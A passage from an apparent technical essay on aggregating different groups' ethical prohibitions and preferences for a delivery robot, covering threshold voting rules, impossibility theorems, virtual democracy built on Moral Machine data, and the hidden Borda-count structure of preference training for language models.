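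Another way to avoid deadlock is to vote on the actions in order and permit the last one automatically if the groups have forbidden all the others. Dietrich and List call such procedures sequential quota rules. When A, B and C each permit a different action, the robot takes the last action on the list, so whoever orders the list chooses the action. Dietrich and List prove that the order cannot reverse any verdict if and only if the thresholds already satisfy their inequality. Therefore, whenever sequential voting prevents a deadlock, the outcome depends on the order.

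Groups may also misreport their prohibitions. Dietrich and List show that under an ordinary quota rule no group can bring a verdict closer to its own view by voting against that view. This removes the incentive to misreport only if groups care about the verdict on each action, and a group may care more about what the robot finally does. Suppose A permits both the lift and waiting but prefers waiting. If A claims to forbid the lift, the lift has two objections, so a majority vote rules it out and the robot waits.

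A theorem from outside robotics shows how requiring that some action remain permitted restricts the choice of voting rule. Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, study how a society decides which of its members belong to some group, such as a nationality. In one of their examples, three people give the answers {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each person leaves somebody out, but the majority includes everyone. If the sets list forbidden actions instead, this is the deadlock in which each group permits a different action and the majority forbids them all. Kasher and Rubinstein require that every answer, including the collective one, include somebody and exclude somebody. The rule must also respect unanimous opinions and judge each person only on the views about that person. Only a dictatorship meets these conditions. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility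 Theorem*, proves this directly by examining which coalitions can settle a question.

This result doesn't apply to the robot because the robot doesn't have to forbid anything. In the example with three answers, the intersection rule excludes everyone. Kasher and Rubinstein's requirement rules out that outcome, but it does no harm at the junction.

Miller's theorem drops that requirement. It concerns United States obscenity law, where courts apply "contemporary community standards". Each member of a community judges which works are obscene, and neither a person nor the community may ban everything. Miller requires that a view shared by everyone prevail, that the standard never become stricter when people become more permissive, and that the rule treat all people alike and all works alike. The result must then match the intersection rule whenever each person permits at least as many works as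 there are people. This is the normal case because the set of possible works is very large, and the result agrees with the table. With fewer options, lower thresholds are possible. For example, with five groups and three actions, the threshold can be four objections.

The conclusion depends heavily on the condition that all works be treated alike. Miller defends this condition by arguing that nobody has found an objective way to compare works. A robot's designer, however, can compare actions by their risk of injury, and so has a good reason to set a lower threshold for banning cutting through a queue than for banning crossing a courtyard. The conclusion is uncomfortable even for obscenity, since a rule that needs every adult's agreement would ban almost nothing. Miller's later paper, *The Problem of Obscenity*, concludes that community standards "do not and cannot exist".

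### Errors about a shared norm

If the groups are all trying to follow one norm, a designer can choose the threshold based on its error rates. Developers of language models often make a similar assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems reduce people's conflicting ratings to a majority label and discard the rest as noise.

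Suppose five groups judge independently. Each wrongly forbids a harmless action with probability 0.1 and misses a real prohibition with probability 0.2. The union rule permits a harmless action only if all five groups do, so it wrongly forbids one with probability $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. It misses a real prohibition only if all five groups miss it, which has probability $0.2^5 = 0.0003$. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

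| Threshold | Wrongly forbids a harmless action | Misses a real prohibition | Best when a miss costs this many times as much as a false prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0.41 | 0.0003 | 51 to 1,845 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0067 | 1.4 to 51 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.04 to 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.26 | 0.001 to 0.04 |
| 5 (intersection) | 0.00001 | 0.67 | 0.00003 to 0.001 |

The last column assumes that an action is as likely to be prohibited as not before anyone looks at the votes. To derive it, let $x$ be the probability that a group wrongly forbids and $y$ the probability that it misses. After $k$ objections, forbidding the action has the lower expected loss if

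$$o \left(\frac{1-y}{x}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{y}{1-x}\right)^{n-k} > \frac{\text{cost of a false prohibition}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Here $o$ is the prior odds that the action is prohibited, which are 1 in the table. Each objection multiplies the left side by 8, and each permission multiplies it by 2/9. A single objection among five groups leaves odds of about 1 to 51 that the prohibition is real, so forbidding the action is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 51 times as bad as a false prohibition. If a miss is more than 1,845 times as bad, the robot should avoid the action even when nobody objects.

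When the two mistakes are equally bad, majority rule is best. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false prohibition, the best threshold is two, which is neither the union rule nor the majority. The best threshold also depends on the prior odds that an action is prohibited. If only one action in twenty is prohibited, every figure in the last column rises by a factor of 19, and the union rule is best only when a miss is between about 970 and 35,000 times as bad as a false prohibition.

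With more groups, it matters much less how bad a miss is compared with a false prohibition. With fifty groups, the same error rates and even prior odds, a harmless action draws about five mistaken objections on average and a real prohibition draws about forty correct ones, so most thresholds in between work well. The best threshold is 21 objections when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 20 when a miss is a thousand times worse. The union rule is best only if a miss is more than $10^{31}$ times as bad as a false prohibition. A violation can therefore be serious enough to justify the union rule when there are a few independent groups, but hardly ever when there are fifty.

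Voting improves accuracy only if the individual judgments are good enough. If sparse records lead each of five groups to forbid 60 percent of harmless actions, a majority vote forbids 68 percent of them. In the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, where each constraint came from the records of a single task, neither the union rule nor averaging recovered the walls. When records are that sparse, more data will help more than a better threshold.

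### When the groups' errors have a common source

The figures for five groups also assume that their errors are independent. Shared training data can break this assumption. A designer might train one network on records from the whole building and then adapt it to each group. If those records contain no trips through the east stairwell, all five versions may forbid the stairwell because of the same missing data. Assuming the same reward for every group can also produce shared errors. If the designer overestimates how much people want to use the lift, every group that seldom uses it will appear to forbid it.

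Suppose the individual error rates stay at 0.1 and 0.2, but half of each group's errors now come from a fault that affects all five groups at once:

| Threshold | Wrongly forbids, independent errors | Wrongly forbids, half of errors shared | Misses, independent errors | Misses, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.0086 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.11 |
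| 5 (intersection) | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The shared fault makes the union rule miss real prohibitions about 300 times as often as before, and makes the intersection rule wrongly forbid harmless actions about 5,000 times as often. Each rule therefore loses the advantage a designer would choose it for. Adding more groups trained on the same data would not help, because the shared fault alone produces error rates of 0.05 and 0.10.

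When people share errors, a lack of objections is also much weaker evidence that an action is acceptable. If errors are independent and the prior odds are even, the robot should avoid an action to which nobody objects only if a miss is more than 1,845 times as bad as a false prohibition. If half of the errors are shared, that threshold falls to about seven times.

The designer can test for shared errors on actions known to be harmless, such as walking through an empty hall. If the groups' errors were independent, all five would wrongly forbid the same harmless action once in 100,000 cases. If this happens once in 100 cases, the errors must have a common source, which the designer should correct before choosing a threshold.

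### Giving the affected group more say

When groups really hold different norms, counting objections doesn't account for whom an action affects. Suppose the wheelchair users who need the ramp are added to the three original groups. Only they object to the robot parking on the ramp, while only B objects to the lift, which B's members may never use. Each action has one objection, so a rule with the same threshold for every action must forbid both or permit both.

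Kasher and Rubinstein's work on group membership helps distinguish the two cases, because a person's view of their own membership is plainly special. Under their "liberal rule", a person belongs to the group if and only if they claim to. They prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions. Four concern unanimity, symmetry between people, consistent responses to changed votes, and judging each person separately. The fifth, the liberal principle, says that the group cannot be empty if anyone claims to belong, and cannot include everyone if anyone claims not to. This condition already gives self-identification special weight. Kasher and Rubinstein present their analysis as an exercise in logic and do not argue for the rule.

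Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, study a family of compromises called consent rules. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, give a definition with two numbers, $s$ and $t$, which carries over to prohibitions as follows. Each action in a given state has one affected group:

- If the affected group forbids the action, the rule forbids it when at least $s$ groups do, including the affected one.
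- If the affected group permits the action, the rule permits it when at least $t$ groups do, including the affected one.

The rule therefore requires $s$ objections to forbid the action if the affected group objects, and $n - t + 1$ if it does not.

The thresholds must satisfy $s + t \le n + 2$, a condition included in Samet and Schmeidler's original definition. Suppose the affected group permits an action, but exactly $n-t+1$ other groups object, so the rule forbids it. If the affected group then objects too, there are $n-t+2$ objections. The prohibition should stay in place, which requires $s \le n-t+2$. With three groups and $s = t = 3$, the rule would forbid an action if one unaffected group objected, but permit it if the affected group objected as well.

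In a 1998 draft of the same paper, Samet and Schmeidler used one number for both cases and derived, rather than assumed, the affected person's special role. They required monotonicity, separate treatment of each person, equal treatment of "qualified" and "unqualified", and symmetry. Under their symmetry condition, swapping people's names changes nothing, provided that each person's own issue moves with the name. Ordinary anonymity lacks this proviso, so it would ignore the connection between the wheelchair users and the ramp. With an odd number of people, the resulting rules run from the liberal rule at $s = 1$ to simple majority at the largest value of $s$.

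Suppose the designer sets $s = 1$ and $t = 2$ for the four groups in the building. The wheelchair users' objection is enough to keep the robot off the ramp. If the lift is carrying A's members, the robot may join them, because A permits it and at least one other group agrees. If the lift is carrying B's members, the robot has to wait for the next one, because B is the affected group and objects. B thus keeps its veto only over rides with its own members.

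A company that wants fewer prohibitions could not get around this rule by adding permissive groups, because with $s = 1$ the affected group's objection always stands. Yang and Dimitrov prove that when $s$ and $t$ are both 1, nobody can change another person's status by adding people to the vote or removing them. For many larger values, working out whom to add or remove is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection when there are only four groups, because anyone can try all the combinations by hand.

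Consent rules assume that each action affects a single group, but actions often affect several. For example, a robot crossing the courtyard disturbs everyone sitting there. One extension would hold a threshold vote among only the groups with members present, provided the robot can recognize them.

They can also bring back the deadlock. In the example with the original three groups, suppose A's members are in the courtyard, B's are in the lift and C's are in the corridor. With $s = 1$, each group can forbid the action that affects it. Every group also forbids cutting through the queue, so the robot has no permitted action. Raising $s$ to 2 permits the lift and waiting again, because only B objects to the lift and only C objects to waiting, but it removes the protection that the rule was meant to give B and C.

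## Voting over learned models of people's ethical judgments

A threshold rule forbids or allows each of the robot's actions separately. The groups could instead rank the actions from best to worst and use a voting rule to choose one. One such rule, the Borda count, gives an action one point for each action a voter ranks below it. The table shows the points if each group ranks what it would like the robot to do at the junction. C's members mostly cross the courtyard themselves, but they would rather have the robot take the lift.

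| Action | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the lift | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Wait in the corridor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Cross the courtyard | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cut through the queue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lift wins, although group B forbids it. Each group ranked every option it permits above every option it forbids, but a ranking doesn't show which options the group forbids. B would submit the same ranking if it forbade only the queue.

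Rankings contain information that prohibition sets lack, such as A's preference for the lift over waiting. They also can't deadlock, because some action always wins. But that action may be one that most groups reject. If the robot could only cross the courtyard or cut through the queue, all three groups would rank the courtyard first, even though A and B both forbid crossing it.

### Models that vote in people's place

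A robot can't poll people every time it has to make a decision. In virtual democracy, a designer learns a model of each person's preferences in advance, and the robot decides by a vote over the preferences the models predict. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed.

The method has four steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes. Second, the system uses each person's answers to learn a model of their preferences, which also predicts their preferences over outcomes they never saw. Third, the system combines all the models into one. Fourth, when a car faces an emergency, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that the combined model predicts.

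The comparisons came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two groups. The researchers described each outcome with 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the total number of victims, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

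Each person's model is a Thurstone-Mosteller model, named after two twentieth-century pioneers of the statistics of comparison. It represents an outcome as a list of features $x$ and a person as a list of weights $\beta$, one for each feature. The person's average utility for the outcome is the weighted sum $\beta^{\top}x$. Each time the person judges, random noise with variance ½ shifts the utility of each outcome, and the person picks whichever is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing $x$ over $z$ is then

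$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, someone might give a weight of −0.5 to each person the robot inconveniences. Faced with two routes that differ only in that one inconveniences two more people, they would choose the worse route with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16 percent of the time.

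Fitting a model means finding the weights that make a person's recorded answers most probable. This is quick because the logarithm of that probability is a concave function of the weights, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. To combine the models, Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights of all $N$ voters:

$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In an emergency, the car picks the outcome with the highest $\bar\beta^{\top}x$.

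Noothigattu and colleagues prove that averaging the models gives the same result as a vote. The averaged model gives each ranking of the options a probability, and they treat these probabilities as vote shares. The option with the highest average utility then wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat voters alike, treat options alike (which they call neutrality, a different condition from May's), and never make an option do worse because voters have moved it up. Plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, meets these conditions, and so do the Borda count and many other rules.

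The proof compares rankings in pairs. If option $a$ has a higher average utility than $b$, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. So $a$ has at least as much support as $b$ in every such pair, and a rule that accepted $b$ but rejected $a$ would break one of the conditions.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends this result to weaker notions of what makes one option better than another. Without restrictions on people's rankings, several well-known voting rules can choose one option over another that a majority prefers. But if majority preferences among the options form a consistent order, many rules avoid this fault and select the same option. The rules therefore agree because majority preferences in the model are consistently ordered, which may not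 be true when real people disagree.

### What averaging removes

Averaging produces this orderliness by replacing a population of voters with one noisy voter. Take a single feature on which two options differ by one unit. For 60 percent of people the weight is +2, so they favor the option with more of the feature, and for the other 40 percent it is −4. The average weight is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-4) = -0.4$$

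so the combined model rejects that option. The share of predicted votes in its favor is

$$0.6\,\Phi(2) + 0.4\,\Phi(-4) \approx 0.59$$

Voting among the individual models would select the option with 59 percent support. The averaged model predicts only $\Phi(-0.4)$, or 34 percent, for that option. Every reasonable voting rule agrees with the averaged model's choice only because the rules are applied to the wrong votes.

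The minority prevails here because its weights are larger. Even if stronger feelings should count for more, large weights don't necessarily mean strong feelings. The model fixes the size of the noise, so someone who answers very consistently also gets large weights, and therefore more influence on the average. With 14 answers per person and 23 features, some set of weights will often predict all of a person's answers correctly. Scaling up those weights then keeps improving the fit, so that person's influence can depend on when the software stops.

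Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the majority in the example answered as if their weight were +3 instead of +2, the average would rise to +0.2 and their preferred option would win. Counting each model's vote removes this incentive when there are two options, because voters can do no more than vote for the one they prefer.

Noothigattu and colleagues average the models because a car has only a split second to decide and, in their view, can't consult millions of models in that time. However, the Borda count needs only the pairwise probabilities, which the individual models give directly. An option's score, as an average per voter, is

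$$B(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z \ne x}\Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

With 1.3 million voters and 23 features, comparing two options takes about 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in a small fraction of a second. A random sample of 10,000 voters would be faster and would usually estimate the vote share to within one percentage point. Speed is therefore a weak reason for averaging, and it doesn't apply to the delivery robot, which has only three groups.

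### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step separately from the averaging step. They simulated 20 voters with known weights on 10 features and held Borda votes on sets of five options. The learned models gave the same winner as the true ones 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 features, agreement after 30 comparisons was only 74.6 percent. Moral Machine users made about 14 comparisons each on 23 features, so many of their individual models are probably poor.

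Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters. They also mention a later method that assumes everyone's weights come from one distribution and predicts people's answers more accurately. Such a method typically pulls each person's model towards the average, which makes sense for filling gaps in the data but may hide the unusual voters whose disagreement matters most.

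In simulations with many voters, the averaged model made the same choice as a Borda vote among the individual models 93.9 percent of the time. This was an easy test for averaging, because all the simulated voters' weights came from a single bell-shaped distribution, with no opposing camps.

On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model matched a simulated Borda vote in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1 percent of those with ten. Both calculations start from the same learned models, so their agreement doesn't show that the car would choose what the 1.3 million people would actually choose, or that its choice would be right. If every model had the same bias against older pedestrians, the two calculations could still agree perfectly.

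The figures suggest that reversals like the one in the 60/40 example were rare in this dataset. But many dilemmas are probably lopsided, and any sensible method gets those right. If only one in ten were close, disagreement in 1.8 percent of all dilemmas could mean that averaging gives a different answer in nearly a fifth of the close ones.

### Food donations and kidneys

The approach works better when voters know the subject and answer more questions. WeBuildAI, a project by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, applied it to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. Hundreds of organizations could receive a donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees of the nonprofit. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the models learned from those answers predicted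 individual choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can learn an informed person's preferences.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's judgments more cautiously in a study of kidney exchange. A kidney exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, so that each patient can receive a kidney from another patient's donor. The researchers asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and learned a weight for each type from their answers. Their algorithm first finds the ways to match as many patients as possible, then uses the weights only to choose among these. The workers' preferences could therefore change who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants.

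Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this system involves no vote, and they criticize how it uses the weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient gets nine times the weight. This doesn't mean that society gains nine times as much from treating the young patient, since nearly everyone may agree that the benefit is only slightly larger.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a linear preference model to each participant in datasets on kidneys, food, Moral Machine dilemmas and language-model responses. On kidneys and food, people mostly differed in how strongly they felt, while on the other two they often wanted opposite things. Averaging is much safer in the first situation, because people who want the same things to different degrees are likely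 to agree with the average of their weights, but the robot's groups are closer to the second situation.

### When the predictions are wrong

Even a 90 percent accurate model will predict some votes wrongly, and some voting rules tolerate these errors better than others. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda count is robust, meaning that its result on predicted rankings is likely to match its result on people's true rankings. Rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking are not robust.

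For example, suppose 51 of 100 people rank the lift first and waiting a close second, then the courtyard and the queue. The other 49 rank waiting first and the lift last. A narrow majority prefers the lift to waiting. Prediction errors are more likely when two options are close in someone's ranking, so assume the models get the order of the lift and waiting wrong for 20 percent of the 51 and for none of the 49. About 41 predicted votes then favor the lift, and the predicted majority almost certainly favors waiting.

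Waiting wins the Borda count by 249 points to the lift's 153 on the true rankings, and by about 259 to 143 on the predicted ones. A narrow preference adds only one point per person, so misjudging it changes little, whereas a majority vote gives narrow and wide preferences the same weight. But the Borda count's weighting also makes the lift lose when every prediction is correct, even though a majority actually prefers it.

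### The vote inside language-model training

Developers of language models combine people's judgments in a similar way, usually without calling it a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score $r(y)$ for each response $y$. It usually assumes that the probability of someone preferring $y$ to $z$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

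This is the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Training then steers the language model towards high-scoring responses. If people disagree about which response is better, the single score has to favor one side.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the hidden voting rule is the Borda count, at least in an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. When the fit is as good as possible, each response satisfies

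$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

Both averages are over the responses $z$ that $y$ might be compared with. The left side measures how often people prefer $y$ to a random alternative, which is a rescaled Borda score. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. If developers first reduce the answers to majority labels, as many do, the result is instead Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

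When each group supplies an equal share of the comparisons at the junction, this training gives the lift a reward of 0.47, waiting 0 and the courtyard −0.47. The queue's reward falls without limit because nobody prefers it to any other option. The fitted model predicts that 62 percent of people would prefer the lift to waiting and 72 percent would prefer it to the courtyard. The true share is two thirds in both cases, so the model's predictions are correct only on average.

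The last stage of training can magnify these differences. In the ideal case, the final probability of each action is proportional to its original probability times $e^{k r}$, where $k$ measures how strongly training favours reward. If all actions start equally likely and $k = 1$, the robot takes the lift on 50 percent of trips, waits on 31 percent and crosses the courtyard on 19 percent. With $k = 10$, it takes the lift on 99 percent. As under the intersection rule, the only action it never takes is cutting through the queue. B's objection to the lift lowers its score but doesn't rule it out.

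Wojtowicz and colleagues' account of pooled training seems to conflict with this. They prove that, in their linear model, pooled training affects people's welfare in the same way as letting a randomly chosen participant answer each question. This also follows from matching averages. If the trained model chooses between options with the fitted probabilities, each view gets its share of the decisions on average. If developers optimize more strongly for reward, the option with the highest Borda score wins nearly every time and smaller groups lose their share.

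### Known failures and proposed repairs

One weakness of the Borda count is that near-duplicate options can change the winner. Suppose the queue is left out, and 70 people rank the robot's other options as A does and 30 as B does. The lift gets 140 points, waiting 130 and the courtyard 30. If the designer lists two paths across the courtyard instead of one, the lift gets 210 points and waiting 230, so the robot waits, although nobody's opinion has changed. The extra path adds 100 points to waiting, because everyone prefers waiting to the courtyard, but only 70 to the lift, because 30 people prefer the courtyard to the lift.

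Language models often generate near-duplicates because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it. If each path across the courtyard counts half, the lift wins again, by 140 to 130. Someone still has to define similarity, and two paths that look alike on a map may differ greatly to people who eat lunch beside one of them.

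Training can also overrule a unanimous preference. This can't happen when each response's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute scores from features, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model can rank a response above one that everybody prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens, using an example with only one voter.

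The following numbers fit their example. A person gives speed a weight of 0.5 and quiet a weight of 1, and compares three routes:

| Route | Speed | Quiet | Person's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly slower, slightly quieter route | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward model's weight vector must have length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the fast route and a large difference in speed, so the model puts nearly all its weight on speed and only 0.06 on quiet. It then ranks the quieter route below the ordinary one, although its only voter prefers the quieter route. With several voters, this can happen without an explicit limit, because their disagreements also keep the weights small.

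The failure can still occur with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some set of comparisons by just three voters produces it. They prove the same for small neural networks of any fixed width above one, with suitable bounds on their parameters. At the junction, all three groups rank the queue last, but a reward model with this fault could rank it higher.

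The proposed fix is to choose the comparisons more carefully. If the differences between options are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, but it can still depart from a consistent majority ranking. Real data are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, though a designer could get closer by adding comparisons of routes that differ only in how quiet they are.

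Other repairs change the voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single score. It searches for a policy whose responses people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. For one decision with fixed options, the result is a maximal lottery, a random choice that on average wins or ties a majority contest against every alternative. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. At the junction, that option is the lift, so this repair doesn't help B.

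The lottery matters when majority preferences form a cycle. If C ranked crossing the courtyard first and the lift second, majorities would prefer the lift to waiting, waiting to the courtyard, and the courtyard to the lift. The maximal lottery would then choose each option on a third of trips. This treats the options equally, but the robot would break A's and C's prohibitions on a third of trips each, and B's on two thirds.

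These rules can also be compared by how much welfare they might lose. Let each person's utility for an option lie between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose what they value more. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that with many voters, the best option's average utility is at most

$$\eta\,\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

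times that of the option chosen by Borda or Copeland, however many options there are. Maximal lotteries have half this bound. With $\eta = 5$, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 would choose the better one 99 percent of the time. Borda and Copeland are then certain to achieve only about 20 percent of the best possible average utility, and maximal lotteries 39 percent. These are worst cases, and a rule that looks only at first choices can do much worse when there are many options. But average utility contains no prohibitions, so even a rule with a perfect score could choose something that one group absolutely forbids.

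Another repair is to keep several reward models instead of one. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarizing their voters with a small mixture of models, and Halpern and colleagues developed a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the vote shares in the data. In the 60/40 example, two models would be enough to recover the 59 percent. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split evenly between two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases under mild conditions.

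### Filter first, then vote

The most promising use of these votes is to choose among options that the robot's constraints already allow. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their system to work this way and hold a vote only when a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. They see this as a way to add ethical and legal principles over time, since the vote can decide whatever the principles leave open.

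For a set of available actions $A$ and a set of forbidden ones $F$, the robot chooses

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_{x \,\in\, A \setminus F} B_{A \setminus F}(x)$$

where $B_{A \setminus F}$ is the Borda score among the remaining actions only. At the junction, the result depends on how strict the filter is:

| Filter | Actions left | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection rule | lift, waiting, courtyard | lift, with 4 points to 3 and 2 |
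| Two-of-three vote on each prohibition | lift, waiting | lift, 2 to 1 |
| Intersection rule plus a veto for lift passengers, with B's members in the lift | waiting, courtyard | waiting, 2 to 1 |
| Union rule | none | no vote possible |

Even the weakest of these filters fixes a fault of preference training, because if all groups forbid cutting through the queue, the robot will never do it, however inaccurate the reward model is. With the passengers' veto in place, the vote decides only a question on which nobody has a veto.

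The designer has to remove forbidden actions before counting the votes, because those actions can otherwise influence the choice between permitted ones. In the example with two paths across the courtyard, waiting got enough points to beat the lift only because the paths were included. If the courtyard is forbidden and the designer removes both paths first, the lift beats waiting by 70 votes to 30.

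If a developer trains a reward model on comparisons among all responses and filters out forbidden ones afterwards, the forbidden responses will already have affected the scores. Training only on permitted responses would avoid this, but the developer would need to know the prohibitions in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their averaged model avoids the problem because removing losing options never changes its winner. The model achieves this consistency by averaging the voters' preferences, which removes the disagreement between them.

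The vote can also help when the filter leaves no options. At the junction, a minimum-violation planner breaks the tie between waiting and the lift by choosing the lift because it is faster. A vote between the two also chooses the lift, by 2 to 1, but B's members may find that choice easier to accept when it is made by vote rather than by speed.

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine limits and preferences by setting a minimum for each person's welfare. Their method finds the model that gives the highest average welfare while keeping everybody above the minimum. In effect, the method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They tested it on 2,387 people's preferences over language-model responses. Without a minimum, some people would have been better off if the model had chosen at random. The minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and it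 did so more as it became stricter.

These limits protect people's overall welfare but don't ensure that the robot obeys any particular prohibition. A robot could take the lift against B's wishes and make up for it by waiting in other corridors. That would be fair if B merely dislikes robots in lifts, but not if B thinks they must never be there.

A filter on actions also lets improper reasons influence the vote. Moral Machine's features include gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using them to decide who lives is contentious. If both of a car's options are legal and differ only in whether a man or a woman is at risk, the filter allows both, and the models then vote on gender. To prevent this, a designer has to remove the feature before learning the models. With Moral Machine's data, that would mean merging character types such as "female doctor" with their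 male counterparts and fitting all 1.3 million models again. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the people affected should have a say in design choices throughout a system's development, including its data, its objectives and whether to build it. The list of features is a good place to start, because voting over the learned models can't remove an improper feature.

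## Weighing how strongly groups object

Every threshold rule counts B's objection to the lift as one objection, whether B's members find robots in lifts slightly annoying or intolerable. A designer can account for this difference by replacing each prohibition set with a cost function $c_i(s,a)$, which measures how bad group $i$ considers action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose for now that all groups use the same scale, from 0 to 10, and that each group forbids an action when its cost is above a shared limit $\epsilon$.

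### From prohibitions to costs

The following costs reproduce the original prohibition sets at the junction if the limit is 3:

| Action | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest | Median | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Cut through the queue | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Share the lift | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
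| Wait in the corridor | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |

Capping the largest cost at 3 gives the union rule, because a cost above 3 from any one group is enough to forbid an action. Capping the smallest cost gives the intersection rule, and capping the median gives a majority vote. In general, capping the $q$-th largest cost gives the threshold rule with threshold $q$.

Unlike a majority vote, a cap on the average depends on how far each cost is from the limit. It rules out the lift and allows the courtyard, while a majority vote does the opposite. B's objection to the lift adds 10 to the total, but A's and B's objections to the courtyard add only 8 together, so one strong objection outweighs two weaker ones. Because the average always lies between the smallest and largest costs, the cap never allows what every group forbids and never forbids what every group permits.

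The average is also convenient for constraining whole policies. Each group's expected cost $J_i(\pi)$ is linear in the occupancy measure, so their average is too, and the designer has one ordinary constraint to satisfy. Caps on the smallest or median cost generally lack this property. But a limit on the average does not control how the cost is divided among the groups. If the robot takes the lift on half its trips and waits on the rest, the average cost is 2.5, which is within the limit, but B's expected cost is 5.

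### Why demonstrations give no common scale

If the designer instead recorded B's costs on a scale from 0 to 1, B's objection to the lift would shrink from 10 to 1, and the average cap would allow the lift. The union, majority and intersection rules avoid this problem if each group has a limit on its own scale, because they depend only on whether a cost is above the limit. An average also depends on the size of each cost, so the units must mean the same thing for every group.

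Economists have long argued about which comparisons between people a rule requires. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts John Harsanyi's utilitarian sum with John Rawls's maximin, which favors the option whose worst-off person does best. The sum requires utilities whose sizes are comparable between people, while maximin requires only comparisons of who is better or worse off. If every cost in the table is replaced by its square root, the lift's total falls from 10 to 3.2 and the courtyard's from 8 to 4, so the lift now has the lower total. The courtyard is still better by largest cost, because square roots preserve order. Maximin still requires someone to judge whether B's 10 is worse than A's 4.

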